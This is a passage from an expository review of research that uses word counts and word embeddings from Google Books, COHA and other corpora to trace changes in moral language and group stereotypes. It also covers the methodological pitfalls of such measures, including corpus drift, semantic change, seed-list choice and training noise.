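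A result about prices raises doubts about what the scores measure. Earlier experiments had found that people will pay less for things with bad moral associations. Ramezani and colleagues compared 704 yearly price changes for goods such as gasoline, bread and beef with changes in the goods' polarity in the New York Times. But when a product's associations became more negative, its price tended to rise, with a correlation of −0.14. They found that journalists in these articles had written about price rises in moral terms, for instance by connecting energy prices with political rivalry. A worse score for "gasoline" may therefore reflect bad news about gasoline that year rather than a judgment that using it was wrong.

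### How often writers used moral words

All these methods estimate how writers regarded a thing. To measure how much writers talked about morality, researchers can count words. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, counted 304 words and word stems from the Moral Foundations Dictionary in Google Books from 1900 to 2007. Because "good" is far more common than "righteous" and would have dominated a simple total, they gave each word a score of 100 in its peak year, expressed every other year as a percentage of that peak, and averaged the scores in each set of words. If a set scores 10 points higher in one year than in another, its words were more frequent by an average of 10% of their peak frequencies.

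One set contains general moral words such as "good", "bad" and "evil", and the others correspond to the five moral foundations. The results were as follows:

| Set of words | Course from 1900 to 2007 | Correlation with year |
|---|---|---|
| General morality | Steep fall until about 1980, then steep rise | −0.92 |
| Sanctity | Steep fall until about 1980, then rise | −0.88 |
| Loyalty | Fairly steady rise | 0.97 |
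| Authority | Fall until about 1950, peak in the late 1960s, then fall | −0.37 |
| Care | Gentle fall until about 1960, with rises around the world wars, then steep rise from about 1980 | −0.06 |
| Fairness | Roughly flat, with a decline from the late 1970s | 0.24 |

The row for fairness is unreliable because it averages words that move in opposite directions. When Wheeler and colleagues randomly split each set of words in half, the two halves moved together almost perfectly in the other five sets, but in opposite directions in the fairness set.

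The rebound after 1980 qualifies an earlier conclusion by Kesebir and Kesebir, who counted fifty virtue words, such as "honesty" and "kindness", in American books and found that 74% of them declined over the twentieth century. They looked for an overall rise or fall across the century, which can hide a turn near its end. Wheeler and colleagues speculate that the rebound may have come from the revival of social conservatism under Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan.

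As with counts of "slavery", both praise and attack raise these curves, so none of them shows whether what people approved of changed. Wheeler and colleagues separated the virtue words from the vice words and found that the peak around the late 1960s was especially marked for vice words like "disobey", "dissent" and "rebel". Writers wrote a lot about authority because so many people were defying it. *The impact of terrorist attacks on cultural values as expressed in books* reports that phrases presenting authority as a virtue were much less prominent in American books of the 1970s than in those of the twenty-first century. That fits the fall after the 1960s and suggests some recovery since.

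The steady rise for loyalty also combines two different trends. Its virtue words, which include "family", "group" and "nation", rose steeply until about 1970 and then declined somewhat. Its vice words were flat or falling until the mid-1960s and then rose steeply. Neither list fits its label well. Ramezani and colleagues dropped "family" from their version of the dictionary because writers often use it without moral meaning. The vice words include "immigrant" and "foreign", so an author who argued for welcoming immigrants would raise the count for disloyalty.

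For sanctity, by contrast, virtue and vice words rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.99. This is consistent with writers losing interest in the subject and later regaining it without changing their moral judgments about it. Ramezani and colleagues used different methods and found a similar pattern in COHA, where gods and devils both lost moral relevance. Their scores are almost uncorrelated with word frequency, so their result adds evidence beyond word counts. Religious ideas probably lost some of their place in the moral language of print, at least until about 1980.

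People can easily mistake changes in word use for changes in attitude. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, published an account of the study by Wheeler and colleagues under a headline claiming that people are more compassionate than they were 100 years ago, and more judgmental too. But the study's care words have no overall trend between 1900 and 2007, only a rise in the last decades. These words also cover cruelty and suffering as well as compassion, so a rise could come from more kindness in print or from more violence.

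Preniqi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of moral expression in song lyrics*, used language models to score popular songs from 1960 to 2023 on each virtue and vice separately. Expressions of harm, cheating and subversion increased, while expressions of care and purity declined. A count that combined care with harm might have found little change. These trends differ from what researchers find in books, but hit songs are a small, commercial sample, and the genres that reach the charts have changed a good deal since 1960.

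### Has the moral circle expanded?

According to the idea of an expanding moral circle, concern has spread outward from relatives to strangers, outcasts and animals. If so, words for these groups should have become more closely associated with the language of concern over the past two centuries. Words for relatives should have changed less, because most people have always cared about their relatives.

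To test this, Leach and colleagues chose 84 words, fourteen each for family ("sister"), the ingroup ("colleague"), marginalized people ("beggar", "Jew", "disabled"), outgroups ("enemy", "stranger"), animals, and the environment. For each word, they took its average cosine similarity to words for concern, subtracted its average similarity to words for indifference, and divided the result by the spread of the scores in that decade. They used Hamilton and colleagues' published Google Books vectors, starting with the 1830s because some of the words had no earlier vectors.

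Averaged over all decades, the groups scored in nearly the order that the circle suggests. Family words scored highest at 1.48, followed by the ingroup at 0.80, and outgroups scored lowest at −0.49. But animals scored 0.62, well above marginalized people at 0.29. Taken literally, this would mean writers showed more concern for dogs and chickens than for beggars and the disabled, but the measure could also be picking up something else, such as how often people write about looking after something.

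The scores rose between the 1830s and the 1990s, with a coefficient of 0.12 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.18. If the coefficient is standardized for time as well as for the scores, as the notation suggests, the rise over the whole period is about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with a gap of almost 2 between family and outgroups. Leach and colleagues call the trends "generally quite modest" and note that the differences between groups are typically larger.

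Leach and colleagues found mixed evidence that the margins gained more than the centre. When they ignored the groups and compared the highest-scoring words with the lowest-scoring ones, the difference in growth was close to zero. The exception was words for marginalized people, which gained more than words for family and the ingroup, and by the end of the period scored about as high as words for the ingroup. The confidence interval for this difference in growth runs from 0.02 to 0.47, so the true figure could be large or negligible. They conclude that their results support both the view that everybody gained and the view that people at the margins gained most. The evidence for a general gain is much stronger, but a general gain is not quite an expanding circle, because it would leave strangers as far behind relatives as before.

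The overall rise held up in several checks. Words for all these groups also moved toward pleasant words in general, so the trend might only have shown that writing became more positive about everything. When Leach and colleagues held pleasantness constant, the coefficient fell from 0.12 to 0.09. The rise also remained when they allowed for how often each word appeared. They found almost the same rise in COHA and in a collection of fiction from Google Books, but only 38 of the 84 words had vectors in these smaller collections. Thirteen of those were words for relatives, and only five named marginalized people or outsiders, so this check confirms the general rise but can hardly test whether the moral circle widened.

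Jetter (2025), in *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism*, asked the same question by counting words and got the opposite answer. He measured how often 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000 used morally universal language, which expresses concern for all people and not just for one's own community. This language became markedly less frequent in American English, British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian books. Chinese, Russian and Hebrew books showed the same pattern. He also tested the theory that reason widens moral concern. The vocabulary of reason was correlated with universal moral language, as the theory predicts, but also with the language of communal obligation.

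Both results can be true, since a subject can take up a smaller share of published text while authors write about it more kindly. Suppose authors in 1830 mentioned the poor often and blamed them for their poverty half of the time, while authors in 1990 mentioned them less often but nearly always with sympathy. Leach and colleagues would find a rise, because their score compares concern with indifference regardless of the amount of either. Jetter could find a decline. His method is also more sensitive to changes in what publishers print, because a growing share of technical books lowers the frequency of moral words even if no author's views have changed.

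The count of universal language measures how much attention books gave to moral concern for everyone, while the association score from word vectors measures authors' attitudes toward a group. The association score comes closer to testing whether the moral circle has expanded, because that is a claim about attitudes. But the score covers only English and rises modestly, while the decline in universal language appears in eight languages. Anyone who cites the word vectors as evidence that moral concern has widened should be able to explain why books in all eight came to express it less often.

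Research on Chinese history gives reason to doubt the image of the circle, in which concern begins with relatives and must overcome loyalty to them before it can reach strangers. In an article for Sixth Tone, researchers who studied premodern China report that strong kinship norms went along with loyalty and respect for authority, as expected, but also with a surprisingly high level of care. They attribute this to the Confucian ideal of treating other people's parents and children with the same regard as one's own. If they are right, family loyalty can be a source of wider concern, and a measure that treats the two as opposed would fail to detect this.

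Research on classical Chinese texts can also draw on records of what individual writers did, which the English studies lack. *Surveying the Dead Minds* (2024) describes a method for scoring values in such texts and tests it on officials whose positions on political reform are known to historians. Officials whose writing showed more traditionalism and more respect for authority were more likely to have opposed reform. The relationship was statistically significant but not strong. For modern China, Ma, Peng and Zhu (2025) trained vectors on state-controlled media from 1950 to 2019, but they studied how the state described social groups. Changes in moral language in such media may also reflect changes in policy more than changes in what people believed.

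## How have stereotypes in print changed?

English-language books of the late twentieth century tied occupations and careers less closely to men than earlier books had, and placed openly hostile words less often near Asian surnames. But the traits that books attached to social groups changed much more than how positive or negative those traits were on average. These findings come from stereotype associations, which measure how much closer the words for one group lie to a trait or an occupation than the words for another group do. Such associations are harder to interpret as moral evidence than the curve for "slavery". "Engineer" may lie closer to the words for men because writers thought that women shouldn't be engineers, or just because most engineers were men.

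### Checking occupations against the census

Occupations make a good test case because the United States census records who did each job. Garg and colleagues used nine sets of Hamilton and colleagues' word vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, which they describe as trained on COHA and Google Books. For the present, they used vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. They compared each occupation's stereotype score, called the relative norm distance, with the percentage of women in the occupation minus the percentage of men.

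With the Google News vectors, the census figures for 2015 accounted for half of the variation in the scores of 66 occupations. The historical match was much weaker, from 12% in the 1990s to 29% in the 1930s. The average score across all occupations did closely follow the average share of women, moving steadily away from men between the 1950s and the 1990s. But any two series that rise over the same forty years will look alike, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The check supports a general trend but gives little reason to trust the score of any single occupation.

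Garg and colleagues conclude that a given score corresponds to about the same share of women in any decade, but their appendix gives some reason to doubt this. When they let each decade have its own baseline, occupations with the same share of women scored further toward men in the 1950s than in the 1930s. The difference is about what their model would predict from a fall of 30 percentage points in women's share of an occupation. Scores from a second training algorithm were also further toward men in the 1950s and 1960s than in the decades on either side.

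In every decade, the vectors for occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. Extending the line that Garg and colleagues fitted to all the decades together would put even an occupation with no men slightly closer to the words for men. So a score of zero in the historical vectors does not mean that women held half the jobs.

The match was looser for ethnic groups. Census figures for 2010 accounted for 28% of the variation in the Google News scores for Hispanic surnames but under 7% for Asian surnames. The occupations closest to Asian surnames included "professor", "physicist" and "scientist", which Garg and colleagues link to the stereotype of Asian Americans as a "model minority".

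### Adjectives for women and Asian Americans

Garg and colleagues compared their adjective scores with old surveys, because no census records which adjectives people thought fitted women. In 1977 and 1990, psychologists published ratings of how strongly people associated 300 adjectives with men or women. For the 230 adjectives that were frequent enough in the historical vectors, these ratings accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the scores from the same decades. For stereotypes of Chinese people, the researchers used surveys in which Princeton students chose traits for ethnic groups in 1933, 1951 and 1969. Changes in the students' answers between 1933 and 1969 accounted for 47% of the variation in how the scores changed, although this test covered only about a dozen adjectives.

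The following adjectives leaned most strongly toward women when compared with men, and toward Asian surnames when compared with white ones:

| Decade | Women | Asian surnames |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s | charming, placid, delicate, passionate, sweet | irresponsible, envious, barbaric, aggressive, transparent |
| 1950s | delicate, sweet, charming, transparent, placid | disorganized, outrageous, pompous, unstable, effeminate |
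| 1990s | maternal, morbid, artificial, physical, caring | inhibited, passive, dissolute, haughty, complacent |

The words most associated with women shifted from decorative ones, such as "charming", to words about care and the body. The later words also include "morbid" and "artificial", which fit no familiar stereotype and may be noise. Garg and colleagues warn against relying on the rank of a single word. They report that "hysterical" fell from the top five words associated with women in the 1920s to below the top hundred in the 1990s, while "emotional" became more closely associated with women. Yet in the Google News vectors, "hysterical" was still more closely associated with women than "emotional" was.

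Results for whole lists of words are more reliable. Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", were strongly associated with men in the 1960s, but this association then slowly weakened. At that rate, it would have disappeared shortly after 2020. The gender associations of words for physical appearance did not change significantly over the same decades.

Garg and colleagues also tracked a list of words used to describe outsiders, such as "barbaric" and "monstrous". The association between these words and Asian surnames declined steadily over the century, except around the Second World War. In their account, present-day stereotypes replaced hostile words from about 1950 onward, especially in the 1980s. The 1980s fit the word lists better, since the ten words for the 1950s still include "venomous" and "predatory". The words for the 1990s are milder but still unflattering.

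### How firmly can the changes be dated?

Garg and colleagues looked for sudden changes in stereotypes by correlating each decade's adjective scores with those of every other decade. The largest change for women came between the 1960s and the 1970s, and they connect it with the women's movement. They describe this analysis as exploratory and don't claim to have shown what caused the change.

The date depends on the algorithm and the word list. In their appendix, Garg and colleagues repeat the test with occupations and with vectors from singular value decomposition (SVD), which trains on the same text in another way. The largest breaks were as follows:

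| Words | Skip-gram vectors | SVD vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 1960s to 1970s | 1970s to 1980s |
| Occupations | 1980s to 1990s | 1970s to 1980s |

All of these dates are compatible with a slow effect of the women's movement, but also with other explanations, such as the growing number of women in paid work. The scores show that the description of women changed considerably in the last third of the century, but they provide little more information about the timing.

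Garg and colleagues found two breaks in stereotypes of Asian Americans, one between the 1950s and the 1960s and another between the 1970s and the 1980s. They connect the first with the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965, after which Asian immigration rose sharply, and the second with a second generation growing up. But more than half of the text from the 1960s predates the act, so something else may have started the first change.

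Vectors trained on shorter periods allow changes to be dated more precisely. Garg and colleagues trained vectors on the New York Times from 1988 to 2005, three years at a time, and measured how close words for Islam and words for Christianity were to words for terrorism. Islam had the stronger association throughout, and it grew after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The increases are easy to connect with these events, but they may reflect changes in the news as much as changes in anyone's opinion of Muslims. A reporter covering an attack by Islamist militants will use words for both Islam and terrorism, whatever he thinks of the religion.

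### Traits changed more than their tone

The adjectives for Asian Americans changed a great deal without becoming very positive. Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, found a similar pattern for many other groups. They used Hamilton and colleagues' Google Books vectors for each decade from 1800 to 1999 and studied 14 groups defined by race, nationality, gender, age, body weight or wealth. They represented each group with a list of words that name it instead of surnames, so they could include Black people, whom Garg and colleagues had to leave out.

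For each group, they ranked some 600 traits by how close they lay to the group's names compared with the names of another group. Traits for the poor, for example, were ranked by comparison with the rich. They then measured how many of each decade's top ten traits were still in the top ten a decade later, and how positive those ten were on average, using ratings that people had given the words in earlier research.

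At least half of the top traits changed from one decade to the next, and this was also true of the top fifty. Turnover was greatest for groups defined by race, ethnicity or nationality. Average positivity generally stayed stable. If a group's list loses "cruel" and gains "deceitful", for example, the stereotype's content changes but it remains about as hostile.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion. A trait that slips from tenth place to eleventh counts as a change, while an average over ten traits hides much of the change in each one. Random differences between training runs could also push traits in and out of the top ten. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), which studies gender and racial bias in historical newspapers, tests for this kind of instability by training the vectors five times on the same text and checking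 how much each word's 20 nearest neighbours change. Some of the turnover in the trait lists is probably noise, but noise is unlikely to produce a steady average, so the finding about tone is more reliable.

Over the whole period, books gave the poor the most negative traits, followed by Black, Hispanic and Irish people. Charlesworth and colleagues found that the traits of the three ethnic groups mostly described bad character, while those of the poor described a lack of competence, such as "helpless" and "weak". Tone did change for some groups, including fat people. Their traits were the most positive over the whole period because early nineteenth-century books connected fatness with prosperity and good cheer.

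The surveys of Princeton students suggest that stereotypes weakened more than the books indicate. As Charlesworth and colleagues recount, 75% of the students in 1933 chose "lazy" as typical of Black Americans and 84% chose "superstitious". When the survey was repeated between 2000 and 2007, the figures were 11% and 3%. The later students were reluctant to name any stereotype, so the surveys may overstate how far opinions changed. The books may understate the change, because words about enslavement were among those closest to the names for Black people, and critics of slavery use these words as well as its defenders.

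### Women, men, career and family

In *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, Jones, Amin and colleagues (2019) tracked the gender associations of four areas of life in the same Google Books vectors. They took their words from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts such as "male" and "career". For each area, they calculated the average similarity to eight words for men and subtracted the average similarity to eight words for women.

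Jones and colleagues found that career and science leaned toward men, and family and the arts toward women. All four leanings weakened, and their average size fell from 0.054 at the start of the nineteenth century to 0.019 at the end of the twentieth. The evidence is weakest for science, where the trend was no longer significant after they corrected for testing four areas. Their science words include "Einstein" and "NASA", so the list can't have measured the same thing in 1800 as in 1990.

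The leanings can weaken in two ways, because each is a difference between two similarities. Jones and colleagues therefore examined the similarities separately for career and family:

| Association | Average change per decade | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Women and career | +0.0016 | 0.0008 to 0.0023 |
| Men and career | −0.0001 | −0.0011 to 0.0010 |
| Women and family | +0.0006 | −0.0007 to 0.0019 |
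| Men and family | +0.0021 | 0.0009 to 0.0033 |

Women became more strongly associated with career and men with family, while men's association with career and women's association with family did not weaken. Jones and colleagues had expected women's association with career to grow faster than men's association with family. They based this on the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's account of the "second shift", the housework that women still do after a day of paid work. However, the two rates of growth did not differ significantly, and the estimate for men and family was the higher one.

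These results agree with those of Garg and colleagues on the direction of change in the later twentieth century. They also fit the finding that words for competence became more associated with women while the association between women and words for appearance did not change. In both cases, women gained a new association and kept the old one. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both studies use vectors that Hamilton and colleagues trained. The two studies also describe the timing differently. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line through two centuries, which would hide any sudden break in the 1970s.

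Opinion polls provide a check that doesn't depend on word vectors. *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2020) combined 16 national polls of 30,093 American adults from 1946 to 2018. Respondents said whether traits were truer of women, truer of men or equally true of both. Over time, more people came to believe that women and men were equally competent. But people also became more likely to see women as more affectionate and emotional than men, and no less likely to see men as more ambitious. The public, like the books, seems to have come to see women as more competent while keeping its other stereotypes of them.

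### Fact, belief and norm

A stereotype score for an occupation mixes a fact about who held the job, a belief about who could do it, and a norm about who should. Suppose that "doctor" lay far closer to the words for men in 1900 and only slightly closer in 1990. The change could have come about in any of these ways:

- **The fact changed.** More women practised medicine, so journalists who wrote about hospitals wrote "she" more often. The score would fall even if no writer had changed his mind about anything.
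- **The belief changed.** Writers stopped claiming that women lacked the nerve for surgery. Novelists could then invent women doctors even while medical schools still refused to admit women.
- **The norm changed.** Writers had always known that women could practise medicine, but had thought that a mother belonged at home, and they stopped thinking so.

Only the norm is a moral view. People often used the belief to justify the norm, but a writer could give up the belief and keep the norm. A falling score is therefore evidence of moral change only if something rules out the other two explanations.

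The score can fall even when writers are defending the old norm. Texts arguing that women should not be doctors bring the vectors for "woman" and "doctor" closer together, as do texts arguing that they should. A period of fierce argument over women doctors could therefore look like a period of growing acceptance.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their scores mix facts with stereotypes, since even a neutral observer would have connected women with science more often as more women became scientists. Census figures can help to separate the two. In one test, Garg and colleagues used 44 occupations that present-day Americans had rated by how strongly people stereotype each one as male or female. The ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the Google News scores, and the census figures for 45%. When the researchers put both into one model, the census figures no longer made a significant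 contribution, so the scores were closer to people's stereotypes about a job than to the actual mix of men and women doing it.

This shows that the scores reflect more than the facts, at least in recent news. But a rater who calls nursing a woman's job might mean that women usually do it, that they are better at it or that men ought to leave it to them, so the test can't separate beliefs from norms. It also can't be run for 1910, because nobody collected such ratings then. It is also unclear whether the extra lean toward men in the 1950s reflects a belief or a norm. A change in who did the work can't easily explain it, because that comparison allows for the share of women in each job. It might come from the postwar ideal of the housewife, which was a norm, but it might also come from a belief about women's abilities or a peculiarity of the texts.

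Surveys can measure belief and norm separately. Jones and colleagues cite one standard question on whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as other mothers, and another on whether it is better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman takes care of the home. The first is mainly about a fact, and the second is about how people should live. American support for the traditional view dropped sharply in the 1970s and 1980s, and the change slowed in the mid-1990s. The surveys are direct evidence that the norm changed in these decades, and the scores add little to it. For the nineteenth century, historians have the scores but no surveys that could show which of the three the scores reflect.

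### Which findings have held up?

Later research supports the finding that the tone of stereotypes changes slowly, though much of it comes from the same researchers. *Historical Attitudes Towards Stigma* (Sanjeev, Charlesworth and Banaji, 2021) reports that attitudes toward 62 stigmatized identities were strongly negative and persistent from 1800 to 1990. *Identifying and predicting patterns of stereotype change across 72 groups* (Charlesworth, Banaji and Hatzenbuehler, 2023) extended the work to four text sources and the years from 1900 to 2015. These sources included the New York Times archive and text from the internet, according to Kellogg Insight's *How have social stereotypes changed over the last century*, so the study depends less on Google Books. Charlesworth concludes that a society can appear to make progress while "hidden messages" about its groups persist.

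The match with employment figures has held up less well. *Gender bias in machine learning* compares official labour statistics with references to men and women in 43,368 texts. For managers, the two did not differ significantly. Most clerical workers are women, but the texts referred to them mostly as men, and the odds that a reference was to a man were about eleven times the odds in the workforce. Among skilled farm, forestry and fishery workers, men outnumber women by 3.5 to 1 in the workforce and by nearly 14 to 1 in the texts. These results are compatible with the correlation that Garg and colleagues found, since a text can rank jobs roughly correctly and still exaggerate the share of men in most of them. They also fit the same study's finding that even evenly balanced occupations leaned toward men. But they make it riskier to infer from old texts how many women did a job.

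Two papers from 2025, *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* and *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China*, extend the use of word vectors to other countries. Japan's institutions changed abruptly after it lost the war, and China went through a revolution and then market reform. The dates of these upheavals are known in advance, which usefully limits researchers' freedom to pick an event that fits a curve. However, the two papers can't confirm what happened in American books, and the dates given for changes there remain the least secure of the early findings.

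Another line of research casts doubt on scoring whole groups. Lists of Asian surnames or of names for Black people don't separate men from women. PsyPost's *A 120 year timeline of literature reveals distinctive patterns of invisibility* describes a study by Schug and colleagues of whether books overlook Black women and Asian men, who don't fit the gender stereotypes of their racial groups. In earlier experiments, people were more likely to forget statements by members of these two groups. If books also overlook them, a score for "Asian" or "Black" mostly describes the members of the group that writers chose to write about.

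## When does a curve show changed attitudes rather than changed words or books?

A moral curve can move even when moral views don't change. The mix of books can change. The tracked word or the seed words can change meaning. Training noise can look like a trend, and writers can discuss a wrong more often without judging it differently. Researchers can test for each of these separately, but most of the studies described so far tested for only some.

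### Changed books

*Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* points out that Google Books is like a library with one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a book that nobody borrowed. "Frodo", the name of Tolkien's hobbit, first appears in the fiction part of the collection in the mid-1950s and then becomes less frequent, apart from a few spikes, although Tolkien remained popular. But a prolific author counts once for each book. Upton Sinclair published eleven novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and for most of the Second World War "Lanny" was more frequent in fiction than "Hitler". New editions also count under their own dates, so a sermon from 1790 reissued in 1850 counts as evidence about 1850.

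The growth of scientific writing is a bigger problem, because it changes the whole collection in one direction. To find out which words set two decades apart, the same study uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left( p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i} \right)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of word $i$ in the two decades, and $m_i$ is their average. The total is 0 if every word has the same share in both decades and 1 if the decades have no words in common. Each word contributes one term to the sum, so researchers can rank words by how much of the difference they account for.

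Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the two largest contributors to the change in the general English collection were the opening and closing parentheses, both of which became much more common. Nineteen of the top thirty contributors were years, such as "1975". "Data", "model" and "percent" also rose. "Figure" with a capital letter, as in the caption of a scientific diagram, overtook "figure" in the 1960s. Much of the change in these books was an increase in academic writing.

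A well-known pattern in how often books mention past years probably reflects scientific citation more than cultural memory. Michel and colleagues found that mentions of any given year faded faster as the twentieth century went on, and concluded that society was forgetting its past more quickly. But scientists put years in their citations and mostly cite recent work. In fiction, where citations are rare, mentions of successive years don't reach higher and higher peaks as they do in the general collection.

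The same growth could explain the decline in general moral words that Wheeler and colleagues found up to about 1980, but hardly the rise afterwards. Scores based on word vectors are less sensitive to this growth than word counts are, but it can still distort them. Medical books put "disabled" near "care", and Leach and colleagues used "care" as a sign of moral concern, so some of the apparent increase in concern for marginalized people could come from a growing literature on nursing.

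The best control is to repeat the analysis on text that the growth of science didn't affect. *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* recommends the fiction collection, but only its second version, from 2012. The first version contained so much medical writing that "patients" was among the words that best distinguished its 1980s texts from its 1950s texts. COHA is the other obvious choice because its mix of genres is steady. However, newspapers enter it in the 1860s, so anyone using it to confirm the drop in the "slavery" curve in that decade would have to leave them out.

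A simpler check is to look at when the changes happened. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (2018), which also uses Google Books, reports that 71% of the changes it found in American English came before 1900, when there was less scientific text, and that later changes behaved no differently. The growth of scientific text in the twentieth century can't explain why the word "slavery" became less common in the 1860s, but it could still explain changes in stereotypes between the 1960s and the 1990s.

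Scanning errors affect the start of the period. Printers around 1800 still used the long s, which scanning software often misread as an f. Among the largest changes in Google Books between the 1800s and the 1810s are falls in "fame", "fo" and "thofe", which are mostly misreadings of "same", "so" and "those". The same error turns "sin" into "fin" and "slavery" into "flavery". A researcher who starts a curve in 1800 should check whether the trend remains without the first decade or two.

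No control can recover writing that nobody printed or kept, and language models trained on old text have the same gaps. A curve also lags behind events. *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* cites earlier research on the emotional content of books that suggests a delay of about ten years, so even a real change in attitudes may show up in the wrong decade.

### Changed words

A word's vector in a given decade is roughly an average over all its uses. If the word acquires a second sense, the vector moves toward that sense's neighbours as the new use spreads, even if nobody's opinions have changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers always treat the old sense as mildly good, with a score of +0.4, and the new one as mildly bad, at −0.4. When the new sense makes up 10% of uses, the word scores about +0.32. When it makes up 60%, the word scores about −0.08, so the curve has gone from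 positive to negative without any change in writers' attitudes.

For example, the curve for "gay" can mislead because most of it predates the word's modern sense, which Xie and colleagues dated with the *Historical Thesaurus of English*. In the supplement to their study, they report that the word's moral relevance rose significantly between 1800 and 1999, while its polarity showed no significant trend. These results don't show that people came to see homosexuality as a moral matter without condemning it any more or less than before.

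Researchers can easily look up one word in a historical dictionary, but looking up ten thousand is laborious. When they rank all common nouns, they can at least print each word's nearest neighbours at the start and end of the period. If the neighbours of "propaganda" change from missionaries to lies, a reader will see that the word has come to refer to something else. Tracking a practice under several names also helps, because "bondage", "servitude" and "slavery" are unlikely to acquire new senses at the same time.

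### Changed seed words

The seed words can change meaning too. If "honour" or "purity" meant something different in 1830, a modern seed list may misplace the good end of the scale, and every word measured against it will seem to move.

Hellrich, Buechel and Hahn (2018), in *Modeling Word Emotion in Historical Language*, tried to measure this drift directly. Nobody from the 1830s is available to fill in a questionnaire, so they recruited two doctoral students experienced in reading nineteenth-century English and asked them to rate 100 common words as a person of the 1830s would have. The ratings ran from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral. For pleasantness, the correlation with modern ratings was 0.66. Most pleasant words had stayed pleasant, but with notable exceptions:

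| Word | Pleasantness, 1830s (as judged by experts) | Pleasantness, modern |
|---|---|---|
| daughter | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| strange | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| divine | 7.0 | 7.2 |

The raters explained "strange" by older senses connected with foreignness, and "daughter" by the later influence of feminism. There were only two raters, and they may have relied on a modern idea of how people in the 1830s felt about daughters. But if they are even partly right, a list that uses family words to mark what is pleasant will give misleading results for the period.

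Having too few words apparently does more damage than including a few outdated ones, so using only words whose meaning has stayed the same may not help. Hellrich and colleagues tested this with 19 words from a list of stable words proposed by Hamilton and colleagues, and with a general list of about a thousand modern words. They used each list to predict the experts' ratings from COHA texts of the 1830s. The long list did better in all six combinations of methods, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.37, against 0.04 to 0.31 for the short one. Only one of the six differences was statistically significant, since 100 words make a weak test. On modern text, where the test was much larger, the long list did clearly better.

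The lower correlation for older text is more worrying. The best method's predictions for modern text correlated with modern ratings at 0.56, averaged over pleasantness and two other dimensions of emotion. The best result for the 1830s was 0.37. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different words, but the drop contrasts with the steady accuracy that Xie and colleagues found across two centuries. In their test, giving "daughter" its modern meaning could not lower the classifier's accuracy, because the correct answers were modern too.

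Even in modern text, the choice of word list can decide the result. For *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 influential papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier bias studies. Some lists already contained the association they were meant to measure. One for domestic work included "mom", so it was bound to tie housework to women. Antoniak and Mimno also measured how close words for women lay to unpleasant words in two sets of online book reviews, one of romances and one of history and biography. They tried six published lists, with words ranging from "woman" and "she" to "nun", "heroine", "nanny" and "socialite". The difference between the genres was very small with some lists and large with others.

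If six modern seed lists give different results for reviews written in the same few years, we have little reason to trust one list across two centuries. Antoniak and Mimno advise researchers to compare alternative lists and publish all of them. For historical work, one list should ideally come from the period itself, for example from a conduct book or a dictionary of synonyms. Plotting a few words whose moral associations should not have changed also helps. If "murder" moves toward vice as fast as "slavery" does, the most likely explanation is that the use of the seed words changed.

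### Noise that looks like change

Suppose a researcher trains two sets of vectors on two random samples from the same year. No word has changed its meaning, yet every word's vector will differ between the two sets, because each sample contains different sentences. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, prove how large the difference will be on average. Let $x$ and $y$ be two independent vectors for the same word, drawn from the same distribution and scaled to length 1. Their squared distance is twice their cosine distance, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. It is also, on average, twice the sum of the variances of the vector's entries. Therefore

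$$E[1 - \cos(x, y)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i)$$

The expected distance equals the sampling noise, so any noise makes it greater than zero. Rare words have noisier vectors because they occur in fewer sentences, so they will seem to have changed more.

Hamilton and colleagues had proposed a law that rare words change their meaning faster than common ones. To test it, Dubossarsky and colleagues built a corpus in which no change between decades was possible. They took ten million five-word fragments for each year of the twentieth century from the fiction in Google Books, grouped them into decades, and then shuffled them so that each decade contained text from the whole century. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.748 in the real corpus and −0.747 in the shuffled one.

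Frequency explained 67% of the variation in apparent change in the real text and 56% in the shuffled text. They conclude that frequency probably plays a small part in real change. They also ran the same test on a law that Dubossarsky had helped to propose, that typical members of a category change less than unusual ones. The effect was much weaker than he had reported.

*Word Embeddings* (2020) at least partly answers the objection. It argues that averaging vectors over several aligned samples removes much of the noise, and that real and shuffled text then give clearly different results. So the original finding may be partly right, but a researcher can't tell from a single set of vectors.

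This artefact doesn't affect moral curves directly, because they don't use a word's distance from its own past. But noise can still produce a moral trend, because it tends to pull a word's cosine similarities toward zero, which makes the word look more neutral than it is. Google Books has over a hundred times as many words for 2000 as for 1800, so a word for something writers had always condemned could start near the border between virtue and vice and move steadily toward vice as the vectors improved. The "slavery" curve has roughly that shape. Noise is probably not the main explanation, since "slavery" is a common word, but nobody can rule it out from the curve alone.

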